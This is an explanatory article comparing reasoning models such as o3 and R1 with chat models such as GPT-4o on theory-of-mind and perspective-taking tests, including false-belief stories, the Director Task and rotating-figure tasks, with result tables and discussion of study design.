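# Does Extended Reasoning Improve Perspective Taking in AI Models? Reasoning Models and Chat Models on Theory-of-Mind Tasks

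## Perspective taking, egocentric errors and reasoning models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The term dates from a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Perspective taking, a narrower skill within theory of mind, is working out what another agent sees, knows or believes when that differs from one's own view, knowledge or beliefs. Psychologists built tests of both for children, and since about 2023 researchers have given these tests, and many new ones, to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

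In 2024 and 2025, companies offered both chat models and reasoning models. A chat model answers immediately unless the prompt asks for intermediate steps. A reasoning model has had extra training that makes it write out a long chain of thought before answering. The chain of thought brings large gains in mathematics and programming, but those gains don't show whether it also helps a model answer from the point of view of someone who has less information than the model.

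### The false-belief test

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the best-known test in 1983. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) retell it in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. Maxi and his mother store chocolate in the blue cupboard, and Maxi leaves for the playground. While he is out, his mother takes the chocolate, eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard. Where will Maxi look for the chocolate when he comes home?

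In the false-belief task, a character who doesn't see an object being moved from the blue cupboard to the green one will look for it in the blue cupboard. Anyone who answers "green" makes an egocentric error, which means using their own knowledge to answer a question about someone else's. In the original sample, none of the children aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

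If Maxi instead stays and watches his mother from the doorway, the right answer becomes "green". Answering "blue" credits Maxi with a false belief although he saw the truth, an error called overattributed false belief. A test needs both versions of the story because the original and its answer are all over the internet. A model may have learned only to answer that the owner will look in the old place, which is right for the original and wrong for the variant. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes of this kind led models of the time to answer incorrectly.

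Adults find the Maxi story easy, but they make egocentric errors too. Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr described the limits of adult performance in 2003, and *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) cites their work as evidence that thinking about other minds takes effort and is prone to error. A model that makes occasional mistakes is therefore not obviously worse than a person.

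Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. A colleague who missed an email about a new meeting time and still thinks the meeting is at three has a first-order belief. If you then tell him the new time but your manager does not know you have, she still thinks that he thinks it is at three, which is a second-order belief. The order is the number of minds in the question, not counting the person or model answering it.

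Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective taking. Level 1 means judging whether someone can see an object, as when a driver realises that the cyclist behind a lorry cannot see her indicator. Level 2 means judging how the object looks, or where it lies, from the other person's position. For example, a 6 on a table looks like a 9 to the diner sitting opposite, and the salt on one diner's left is on the other's right.

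### How a reasoning model differs from a chat model

Chat models and reasoning models both begin as networks trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then train them further. Much of a chat model's later training rewards answers that people prefer. The decisive stage for a reasoning model is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check.

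Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure in unusual detail for the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question they sampled 16 attempts from the current model. A program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the code against test cases, and gave in Science News' account a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. (A further reward, for correct layout, does not matter here.) Each attempt then received a score relative to its group:

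advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely and the text of low-scoring attempts less likely. Nobody grades the intermediate steps. With this training, the experimental version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. Its answers also kept getting longer and began to include passages that re-examined earlier steps. The released model, R1, went through further stages, including training on examples of readable reasoning and training for general helpfulness.

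A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes before its answer. Users can read R1's trace in full. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, explains why the company hides the raw trace and shows users only a summary. Many reasoning models also have an effort setting, typically low, medium or high, which controls how much they reason before answering. Chat models have no reasoning trace or effort setting, but a user can get something similar to a trace by asking the model to reason step by step, which is called chain-of-thought prompting.

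Five models recur in the experiments. OpenAI announced GPT-4o, the main chat model, in May 2024 (*Hello GPT‑4o*, 2024). DeepSeek released its chat model V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. OpenAI launched the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025).

All five models have successors. OpenAI (2026) withdrew GPT-4o and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time most use had moved to GPT-5.2, and it has released newer models since. o3 is no longer available in ChatGPT either. In April 2026 DeepSeek (2026) released V4, which combines a thinking and a non-thinking mode in one model. According to heise online's *AI Model DeepSeek v4*, its reasoning can be set to none, high or maximum. Results for o3 or R1 therefore describe models from early 2025, and they apply to later models only as far as somebody has tested them.

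### Why reasoning might help, and why it might not

The best reason to expect a gain is that a reasoning trace lets the model list who saw what. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) gives several examples. In one story, a girl called Ama keeps a seat free for Abi, who has gone home sick. Ama later claims that she had not been saving the seat, because Abi was ill. According to its reasoning summary, Anthropic's model Claude listed the events in order and noted that Ama had spent the morning in a rehearsal, so she had probably not heard the news. It then checked her claim against the list and rejected it. Claude separated Ama's knowledge from the reader's without being prompted to. A chat model that answers in one word cannot write such a list. R1-Zero also learned to re-examine earlier steps when working on mathematics, and this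 habit might help a model correct a hasty "green" before giving its answer.

The way reasoning models are trained counts against this. The training needs a way to check answers, and Guo and colleagues concede that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. It is even harder to check what a person in a real conversation believes. The objection is weaker for story puzzles, which have one right answer and could be used as training problems, but the published training method for R1 rewarded mathematics, code and logic. OpenAI found that human judges preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin on data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. The training may also be limited in what it can add, since de Haan and colleagues cite research concluding that it mostly helps a model find answers its base model could already reach and adds no fundamentally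 new ability.

Long reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct conclusion. De Haan and colleagues gave R1 a story about Jake, whose friend has told him that a box labelled "nike shoes" holds toys. Jake believes his friend. The story then says that Jake, a shoe enthusiast, finds the box, reads the label and is delighted, and the model had to judge whether that is true. R1 first reasoned that Jake knew about the toys and had no cause for delight, but then went back and forth between what he believed and what the story stated, and finally answered "True". Guo and colleagues also report that R1 overthinks some simple questions, and van Duijn and colleagues summarise evidence from theory-of-mind tests that accuracy can fall as traces lengthen.

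An orderly reasoning trace can also lead to a wrong answer. In another of de Haan's stories, a flower stands in plain view on top of a chest, and someone moves it while its owner is at school. Claude's summary tracked every movement correctly but classed the story as "a classic false belief task", and Claude predicted that the owner would go to the chest. Anyone entering the room could see that the flower was no longer there, so the reasoning led Claude to overattribute a false belief. Traces need some caution as evidence in any case, since they do not always include what determined the model's answer.

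### Noticing a perspective and working it out

Much of this disagreement turns on a distinction that Wagner and colleagues draw. On their account a theory-of-mind task has two steps. One must decide whether another mind matters here at all, and how many layers deep to go. Then one must work out what that mind contains. They sort errors accordingly:

- Type A: modelling other minds when the task does not call for it;
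- Type B: failing to model them, or stopping too few layers down;
- Type C: choosing the right depth and then drawing the wrong inference.

"Green" in the Maxi story could be a Type B or a Type C error, and the answer alone does not reveal which.

To find out what makes existing tests hard, Wagner and colleagues asked three OpenAI chat models only to name the order of belief that a question requires. They drew 100 questions at random from each of two benchmarks. HiToM uses stories about moved objects, with beliefs up to the fourth order, and FANToM uses conversations that characters join and leave. Answering directly, GPT-4o named the right order for 92% of the HiToM questions and 86% of the FANToM ones. With chain-of-thought prompting, it reached 100% and 92%. By comparison, the older GPT-4's published accuracy at answering HiToM questions was 59%. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the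 difficulty lies in inferring the beliefs, and that these benchmarks hardly test whether a model decides to consider another mind.

The scores were identical when the models never saw the story, which supports their case more strongly than the headline figures do. The order of a question like "What does John think that Mary thinks?" is clear from its grammar alone. The experiment is therefore much more informative about the benchmarks than about whether GPT-4o would notice, in an ordinary exchange, that the other party lacks a fact. It also suggests that extra steps should help reasoning models most when the question already specifies whose view matters, since the model then mainly has to keep track of who believes what. When nothing in the prompt points to a second perspective, the model may never consider one, however long its reasoning trace.

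### Three ways to compare

Many studies compare a company's reasoning model with its chat model, such as o3 with GPT-4o. This shows which product does better, but it cannot show that the reasoning is responsible, because the two may also differ in size, data and nearly a year of general progress. R1 and V3 are a better-matched pair because they share a base model, but all their later training differs, and R1's included far more than reasoning problems.

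A same-weights comparison runs one model with its reasoning on and then off. Training and size stay fixed, so a difference in accuracy points to the reasoning itself. Among the models in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, only Claude allowed this. Any effects of the model's reinforcement learning remain when reasoning is off, so the comparison measures only the contribution of the reasoning trace. It can also understate the benefit of reasoning if the model writes out steps in its visible answer when reasoning is off.

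Running one model at several effort levels shows whether more reasoning keeps helping, stops helping or starts to hurt. These comparisons usually don't include a condition with no reasoning, so the first few steps could still have a large benefit even if accuracy is flat from low to high effort. Sorting a model's answers by the length of their traces is a weaker method. Guo and colleagues note that R1 writes more on complex problems and less on simple ones. Since hard questions lead to both longer traces and more errors, long traces will be associated with wrong answers even if the length does no harm. A drop in accuracy is evidence against the extra reasoning only when the experimenter changes the effort on the same questions.

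### Reading a score

Suppose a test consists of Maxi stories with two possible answers. Guessing yields 50%. A model that always answers from its own knowledge scores 0%, because that knowledge gives the wrong cupboard in every story. Accuracy well below chance therefore suggests that the model is making egocentric errors systematically. Accuracy near chance is harder to interpret, because the model may be guessing, or it may answer from Maxi's view in half the stories and from its own in the rest.

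How far below chance a score must fall before it is unlikely to be the result of guessing depends on the number of questions. On ten two-choice items, pure guessing produces three or fewer correct answers about 17% of the time. On a hundred items, it produces thirty or fewer about four times in 100,000. The mix of items also matters. A model that always answers that the owner will look in the old place scores 100% on false-belief stories and 0% on variants in which the owner watched the object being moved. Averaged over equal numbers of both, its score is 50%, the same as expected from guessing.

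Absolute accuracy also doesn't show how much a model's performance drops when perspectives differ. One model might answer 95% of questions correctly when everyone shares the same view and 80% when views differ, while another scores 70% and 68%. The first is more accurate in both conditions, but its accuracy drops by 15 points when views differ, compared with 2 points for the second. Reasoning could raise a model's accuracy in both conditions, through more careful reading, without narrowing the gap between them.

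## The Director Task: following instructions from someone who sees less

In the Director Task, two people face each other across an upright grid of shelves that holds everyday objects. One, the director, tells the other which object to move. Some cells have an opaque back, so the listener can see what is in them and the director can't. Suppose an open cell holds a cassette tape and a cell with an opaque back holds a roll of sticky tape. If the director says "move the tape", she must mean the cassette, because she doesn't know the roll is there. A listener who reaches for the roll makes an egocentric error.

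Unlike the Maxi story, the task contains no question about anyone's mind, so the listener has to consider the director's view unprompted while looking for an object.

### How often people get it wrong

Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, argued that even adults do not reliably use their theory of mind to interpret what others do. Their director was a confederate who read from a script. Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, report that participants in that study tried to move the hidden object in 30% of the critical cases, and that 71% of participants did so at least once in four such cases. When the hidden object did not fit the instruction (such as a battery in place of the roll of tape), nobody tried to move it, so general carelessness can't explain the errors.

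Keysar and his co-authors had also tried hard to make the director's ignorance obvious. According to *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, the listeners put the object into an opaque bag themselves and swapped roles with the director during practice. Some directors even held a false belief about the hidden object. None of this made the listeners more successful.

The human error rate depends a good deal on how the instructions are worded. Hawkins and Goodman ran the task online, first with the original scripted instructions and then with directors who could type what they liked. Listeners chose the hidden object in 43% of critical cases with the script and in 24% without it. Directors who chose their own words described objects more precisely. Independent judges found that the scripted words fitted the hidden object at least as well as the intended one, whereas the directors'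 own words fitted the intended object much better. On this account, a listener who expects a helpful speaker has some reason to think that "the tape" means the hidden roll.

Rubio Fernandez (2017) raised a more basic doubt about whether the task measures theory of mind or selective attention. A listener could succeed by learning to ignore certain cells, without considering what the director sees. *Error rate on the director's task* included a version in which participants followed a rule instead of a director's perspective. They made errors in 3.9% of the experimental trials, compared with 16.7% in a Level 1 perspective-taking version and 10.0% in a Level 2 version. Taking a perspective does seem to add difficulty, but human error rates for it range from 10% to 43% in these studies, so no single rate can serve as the standard for a model.

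### The version for language models

In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the task to two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and two chat models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A program generated 8,000 pictures of four-by-four grids, varying how many objects matched the director's description. Each picture had a text version that listed the contents of every cell and marked as blocked those the director could not see into. The models answered by naming a cell, such as C2.

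The task varied two demands independently. Under the visual demand, at least one object hidden from the director could be mistaken for the one he meant. Under the spatial demand, the director asked for the leftmost or rightmost object "from my point of view", and since he stood opposite the model, his right was the model's left. "Topmost" and "bottommost" mean the same from both sides, so they served as the comparison. On some trials the director said "from your point of view" instead, so a model could not succeed by always swapping left and right.

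Prunty and colleagues class both demands as Level 2, although judging whether the director can see an object is Level 1 by the usual definition. They have in mind that the model must also suppress its own view of the shelf when choosing an object.

A single shelf with four mugs can show the task's demands. The columns run from left to right as the model sees them.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
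| Height of mug | 12 cm | 8 cm | 10 cm | 9 cm |
| Back of cell | opaque | clear | clear | opaque |

If the director asks for the largest mug, the egocentric choice is A, the largest of all four. He can see only B and C, so the right answer is C. Now he asks for "the rightmost mug from my point of view", which combines both demands. Each way of handling them leads to a different mug:

| | Hidden mugs counted | Hidden mugs left out |
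|---|---|---|
| Model's own left and right | D | C |
| Director's left and right | A | B |

Only B is correct. A model that turns the shelf round but forgets the opaque backs picks A, and one that remembers the backs but doesn't turn the shelf round picks C. All three wrong answers leave out some part of the director's perspective, so the choice of cell can show which part the model missed.

### Accuracy when the views differ

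The main results are estimated probabilities of a correct answer, averaged over pictures and text, for requests with a position word spoken from the director's point of view. "Shared" means the demand was absent, and "different" means it was present.

| Model | Visual: shared | Visual: different | Spatial: shared | Spatial: different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| o4-mini | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
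| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

o3 is the most accurate model in every column. It also appears to lose the most when objects are hidden, 60 points against 32 for GPT-4o, while GPT-4o-mini hardly seems to mind. That last result should arouse suspicion. Each visual figure averages over the spatial demand, so the "shared" column for GPT-4o-mini includes trials on the director's left and right, where it almost never succeeds. A model that is already close to zero has very little left to lose.

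Separating the four combinations makes this clearer. For trials with both demands, the appendix prints only an average over the four models, 0.087, but the regression coefficients that Prunty and colleagues publish yield an estimate for each model:

| Model | Neither demand | Hidden competitor only | Director's left–right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
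| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

o4-mini scores about 0.06 when both demands apply, which is what picking one of the sixteen cells at random would give. o3 has no trouble with the director's left and right on their own. Its small spatial loss in the first table, from 0.85 to 0.77, comes entirely from trials that also had a hidden competitor.

The appendix isolates the visual demand across all types of request, including those with a size word or no comparison, but excludes the left–right trials. With this demand added, o3 falls from 0.98 to 0.59, o4-mini from 0.93 to 0.50, GPT-4o from 0.61 to 0.20 and GPT-4o-mini from 0.74 to 0.20. In percentage points, o3 now loses the least (39) and GPT-4o-mini the most (54). This suggests that hidden objects appeared to affect o3 most in large part because the weaker models' scores were already too low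 to fall much further.

Prunty and colleagues compare conditions by odds ratios, and on this measure o3 still shows the largest drop. Its odds of a correct answer fall from about 55 to 1 down to 1.4 to 1, a factor of 39, compared with 13 for o4-mini and 6 for GPT-4o. Odds ratios give great weight to differences near 100% accuracy, where o3 starts.

The gap between o3 and GPT-4o may be the most useful measure of what reasoning adds. o3 leads by 38 points when nothing relevant is hidden and by 39 when something is. Its lead therefore holds when the views differ, but doesn't visibly grow on the trials that require taking the director's view. On left and right, however, GPT-4o loses 33 points while o3 loses none.

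o4-mini spoils any simple account of that second result. It is a reasoning model too, and with "leftmost" or "rightmost" it scores 0.95 when the director says "from your point of view" and 0.19 when he says "from my point of view". It has no trouble with left and right as such, only with somebody else's. On these trials it does worse than GPT-4o, although it beats GPT-4o-mini, the chat model nearer to it in class. Whatever lets o3 turn the shelf round, trained reasoning alone doesn't guarantee it.

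### Poor vision and other explanations

A model might fail because it misreads the picture, for instance by overlooking that a cell has a dark back. The text grids remove this problem because they name each object, give its size and label the blocked cells. Averaged over the four models and excluding the left–right trials, accuracy when nothing relevant is hidden is 0.95 on text grids and 0.74 on pictures. With a hidden competitor, it falls to 0.42 on text and 0.29 on pictures. For o3, the coefficients imply an accuracy above 0.99 on text grids without a hidden competitor and 0.64 with one. Poor vision lowers the scores, but it can't be the whole cause of the drop.

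The evidence that the remaining errors are egocentric is decent for left and right but weaker for hidden objects. Prunty and colleagues plotted where each wrong answer lay relative to the correct one. When the director asked for the rightmost object from his side, every model except o3 tended to choose objects far to its own right. For hidden objects, the paper doesn't report how often the wrong answer was the hidden competitor. Some wrong answers could come from misjudging an object's size or misreading a description such as "blue, non-striped item of clothing".

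The inference is fairly safe for o3, which errs on about 2% of trials without a hidden competitor and 41% of trials with one, on the same kinds of request. It is weaker for GPT-4o, which fails on 40% of trials even when nothing relevant is hidden. The human experiment in *Error rate on the director's task* did count choices of the hidden object, which accounted for 15.8 of the 16.7 percentage points of error in the Level 1 version.

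With a hidden competitor, o3 scores 0.72 when the request has no size or position word, but 0.54 when it asks for the largest or smallest object. This difference fits the human literature. When the request is for the largest or smallest object, the hidden object can match the words better than the one the director means, as the roll of tape does in the scripted human version.

### Trained reasoning against prompted reasoning

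All four models worked in a loop with two tools, "think" for writing out a chain of thought and "submit" for giving the answer. The instructions told every model to do some reasoning before acting. GPT-4o could therefore reason step by step too, and the experiment compares it with o3, a model trained to reason, rather than testing reasoning against no reasoning.

Prunty and colleagues don't report how often the chat models used "think". In the two sample exchanges in the appendix, the model goes straight to "submit". If GPT-4o used "think" often, the gap between the models understates the benefit of reasoning over answering immediately. If it rarely did, the gap is closer to a direct measure of that benefit.

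o3 and GPT-4o differ in more than their reasoning, so it is unclear how much of o3's lead comes from reasoning. The experiment also doesn't show whether more reasoning would have helped with the hidden objects, because o3 and o4-mini ran only at medium reasoning effort.

### Newer models and simpler scenes

Two later studies tested newer models on a simplified version of the task instead of the Prunty grids, with a few blocks on a table and a partition that hides one of them from the director. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on twelve scenes. When the models were asked which block to move and answered without a chain of thought, they chose the hidden one in 78% of cases and the correct one in 12%. Nearly all the correct answers came from Gemini 3.0 Pro, which got all twelve scenes right, while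 seven models got none right.

To check that the models could see the blocks and understand "largest", Zhang and colleagues removed the partition or moved the director to the model's side of the table, so that the largest block in view became the right answer. All seven models they tested this way scored at least 11 out of 12, including six that had scored 0 or 1 on the original scenes.

A second prompt told each model to first state which blocks the director could see, then choose. The average score rose from 12% to 59%, but the gains varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 out of 12 and GPT-5.5 from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. Ideally, a model would do roughly this in its reasoning trace without being asked. With only twelve scenes, any one model's result could change with a different set.

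*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, all reasoning at medium effort. It used 160 scenes with five replies to each, and counted choices of the hidden block directly. With a plain request to move the largest block, GPT-5.5 chose the hidden one in 2% of replies and xAI's Grok 4.6 in 3%. The smaller GPT-6 Luna did so in 37%, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, in 25%.

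GPT-5.5 chose the hidden object 10 out of 12 times in the study where it answered without a chain of thought, and 2% of the time in the study where it reasoned. This suggests that reasoning helps, but the two studies also used different scenes, labels and wording, so the comparison is weaker evidence than switching reasoning on and off within one experiment.

The count also supports the worry about the Prunty errors. GPT-5.6 Luna failed to choose the right block in 40% of its replies to the plain request, but it chose the hidden block in only 5%. In most of its other mistakes, it chose the visible block with the largest number painted on it. Scoring the answers only as right or wrong would have made this look like a large failure of perspective taking.

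Guo and colleagues found that most of the models did worse when first asked which blocks the director could see, although that question had helped in Zhang and colleagues' scenes. GPT-5.6 Terra chose the hidden block in 92% of replies with the question, up from 4% without it, and GPT-5.5 in 14%, up from 2%, even though their reports of what the director could see were mostly correct. The question made no detectable difference to Grok 4.6, which chose the hidden block in 2% to 3% of replies, or to Muse Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, which chose it in about a fifth. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable broadly deployed model at the time, was tested only with the extra question and chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

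Guo and colleagues think that once a model has answered the extra question about the director's view, it takes "which number will you move?" to be about its own view. Qwen's reasoning traces support this. Qwen chose the hidden block 334 times after the extra question, and in 318 of those cases it had correctly noted in its trace that the director could not see the block. In one of these traces, Qwen concluded that "the largest block" probably meant the largest of all.

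A clearer request helps, as we would expect if the trouble lies in how models interpret the request. Guo and colleagues added a sentence stating that the director doesn't know about the blocks he can't see and so refers only to those he can. Qwen and the six GPT models that received the sentence then chose a hidden block in 8% of replies or fewer. Muse Glimmer-30B still chose one in 18% of replies, each time after wrongly listing the hidden block as visible.

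Hawkins and Goodman made a similar point about people, whose errors also depended on what they could reasonably take the speaker to mean. It is less clear that this excuses o3's errors, because the system prompt in Prunty and colleagues' sample exchange already stated that the user had never seen the grid and did not know where anything was.

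## The Rotating Figure Task: how a symbol looks from another angle

The director always stands directly opposite, so a model can work out his left and right by swapping its own. In the Rotating Figure Task, the other person may face any direction, including many where swapping doesn't help. Andrew Surtees, Ian Apperly and Dana Samson published the version for people in 2013, and *Failures in Perspective-taking of Multimodal AI Systems* (Leonard, Woodard and Murray, 2024) summarises the result. People took longer to judge how a number looked to the figure, or which side of the figure a block was on, the more the figure's direction differed from their own. They took the same time at every angle to judge whether the figure could see the object.

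### The pictures and the questions

Prunty and colleagues gave the task to the same four models, with the same tools for reasoning and answering. Each picture shows a room from above, with a person in the middle and a number or letter on the floor. The symbol becomes a different one when turned upside down, as 6 becomes 9 and p becomes d. At 0 degrees the person faces the top of the picture and sees the symbol as the model does, and at 180 degrees the person sees it upside down. The paper's appendix defines 0 degrees the other way round, but the scores only make sense with this definition. An arrow marks the person's line of sight, because in pilot runs the models struggled to tell which way the person was facing.

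There are five sets of 3,000 pictures:

- Control 1 asks what the symbol is and whether it lies on the left or right of the picture.
- Control 2 asks for the colour of the wall in front of the person, and which side of the picture that is.
- Test 1 (Level 1) asks whether the person can see the symbol, and whether it is in front of or behind them.
- Test 2 (Level 2) asks what symbol the person sees, and whether it is on their left or right.
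- Test 3 puts two symbols in front of the person and asks what the one on their left, or on their right, looks like to them.

Test 3 has one question per picture and the other sets have two, which makes 27,000 trials for each model.

### Whether the person can see the symbol

Prunty and colleagues sorted the trials into four bins by the angle between the two views. On Test 1, where guessing yields 0.50, o4-mini scored about 0.98 when the views were nearly aligned or nearly opposite, and about 0.82 at the angles in between. o3 scored between 0.74 and 0.79 at every angle, hardly better than GPT-4o, which ranged from 0.67 to 0.79. GPT-4o-mini scored close to chance on "in front or behind". On "can see or cannot see", its score rose from 0.40 with aligned views to 0.75 with opposite ones, which is hard to explain as any kind of perspective taking.

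At the intermediate angles, both GPT-4o and o4-mini did worse when the person faced right rather than left. Taking the person's perspective is equally hard in both directions, so some of the errors probably come from how the models process the image.

### How the symbol looks, and on which side it lies

The Level 2 scores vary much more with the angle:

| Question | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
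|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | o3 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| | o4-mini | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Appearance | o3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| | o4-mini | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Both at once | o3 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
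| | o4-mini | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

GPT-4o-mini's appearance scores are what we would expect if it reported the symbol as it appears in the picture, which is correct when the person shares the model's view and wrong when the person stands opposite. Both chat models' left–right scores fall in the same way. The reasoning models' scores on these two questions instead drop at intermediate angles and recover when the views are opposite.

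GPT-4o's appearance scores don't fit this division. It named 91% of the symbols in Control 1 but scored only 0.32 on appearance with nearly aligned views, where the person sees roughly what the model sees. It may have rotated symbols unnecessarily, perhaps because the instructions told every model to pay attention to whether a number looks like a 6 or a 9 from different angles. o3 and o4-mini also did better on appearance with opposite views than with aligned ones. In Test 3, which should be harder, GPT-4o scored 0.75 and o3 0.77 with aligned views, so an inability to read the symbols can't explain their low appearance scores. The wording of the question seems to affect the scores a good deal.

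### Why reversing works at 180 degrees and not at 90

Prunty and colleagues think the reasoning models use a mirroring shortcut. If the person faces the bottom of the picture, at 180 degrees, a symbol to the right of them in the picture is on their left, and a 6 in the picture looks like a 9 to them. A model can therefore get both answers from two simple rules, "right becomes left" and "6 becomes 9", without representing how the whole room looks from the other side.

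When the person faces the right-hand edge of the picture, at 90 degrees, their left is towards the top and their right towards the bottom. A symbol in front of them lies to the right in the picture whether it is on their left or their right. A model that uses the picture's left and right will therefore always answer "right", and one that swaps them will always answer "left", so each will be correct in half the cases.

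The rule of turning the symbol upside down also fails, because a 6 or 9 now lies on its side in the picture and would still be on its side after the turn. To read it as the person does, the model has to treat the end farthest from the person as the top. If the loop is at the end nearest the person, they see a 6.

The symbols lie within 30 degrees of the line of sight, so the left–right argument holds for every direction between 30 and 150 degrees, which includes both middle bins. A model that only copies or swaps should score about 0.50 in those bins. o3's scores of 0.56 and 0.50 fit this well. o4-mini's scores of 0.67 and 0.63 are somewhat too high for such a model, so it probably did more than copy or swap on some trials.

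The comparison with people also supports the mirroring account. When Leonard and colleagues gave a similar task to a few participants, they took longest to respond at 180 degrees, as expected if people mentally turn themselves or the scene. For the reasoning models, however, 180 degrees was easier than 90 on the separate left–right and appearance questions.

Leonard and colleagues had already seen part of this pattern in GPT-4o, using pictures of a figure beside a cube at eight different angles. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o got much better at left and right when the figure faced the camera, but not at angles between 90 and 180 degrees. However, they had included the mirroring rule in the prompt, instructing the model to reverse left and right if the person faced the camera and to keep them if the person faced away. They gave no rule for a person standing sideways. The result shows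 that GPT-4o could follow the rule, but gives little evidence of what the model would have worked out with a more general prompt.

They also asked GPT-4o what was on the cube without offering answer choices. At around 90 degrees, it often said "E" for an M or W and "0" for a 6 or 9, which is roughly how those symbols look on their sides. Prunty and colleagues' appearance question was also open-ended. Some of the wrong answers at intermediate angles could therefore be egocentric even if the model never confused a 6 with a 9.

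### Fewer egocentric answers, but often still wrong

In Test 3 the model chooses between two symbols and two ways to read each, so guessing would score about 0.25. When the views were opposite, the chat models scored 0.02, far enough below chance to suggest systematic egocentric errors. The reasoning models scored 0.28 and 0.31. They largely did not show this consistent egocentric pattern, but they were barely more accurate than guessing.

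The reasoning models did better when the task made only one demand. When the views were opposite, o4-mini scored 0.80 and o3 scored 0.66 on left and right, while the chat models scored 0.25 or less. But between 90 and 135 degrees, o3's lead over GPT-4o shrank to 6 points on left and right and 10 points in Test 3, and the two were level on appearance. The evidence that reasoning models make fewer systematic egocentric errors is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can work out another person's view.

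o4-mini's 0.80 is surprising after the Director Task, where it scored 0.19 on the director's left and right. Here the question is simply which side of the person a symbol is on, whereas the director's request also required choosing among several objects.

### Misread directions and invalid answers

A model must identify which way the person is facing to take their view, and in Control 2 the models often got this wrong. Even without the ambiguous pictures, in which the person faced close to a corner, o3 named the correct wall colour in 80% of trials, o4-mini in 77%, GPT-4o in 66% and GPT-4o-mini in 44%.

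This may explain much of o4-mini's trouble at intermediate angles. Its left–right score fell by 20 to 24 points there, but its Level 1 score also fell by about 16, and judging "in front or behind" requires only a rough idea of where the person is facing. The same explanation fits o3 poorly, because its Level 1 score hardly changed with the angle. A rough idea of the direction is also enough to tell a 6 from a 9, yet o3's appearance score dropped from 0.60 to 0.33.

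o3 had a different problem, which was that it often gave an answer that wasn't one of the options. In Control 1 this happened in 11% of its left–right trials, compared with almost none for the other models. o3's accuracy there was 85%, but among its valid answers it was about 95%. Prunty and colleagues mention frequent invalid answers from o3 in Test 1 as well, so its flat scores of around 0.75 probably understate how well it can judge what someone sees. As in the Director Task, no model ran with its reasoning switched off.

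### A card, a monkey and 103 models

In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested far more models, but only at 180 degrees. Each item in their benchmark, FlipSet, shows a card with a string such as "81" and a toy monkey on the far side, and the model has to choose what the monkey sees. The option counted as correct is the string turned by 180 degrees ("18"). The other three are the string as it appears to the camera ("81"), a similar-looking string and an unrelated one. Each model answered the 28 items in 12 different orders.

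The 103 models were publicly available and had between 1 and 90 billion parameters. Their average accuracy was 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the best model reached 34%. The models gave the camera's view in 75.88% of all answers. The abstract presents this figure roughly as the share of errors, but the camera's view accounted for about 83% of errors.

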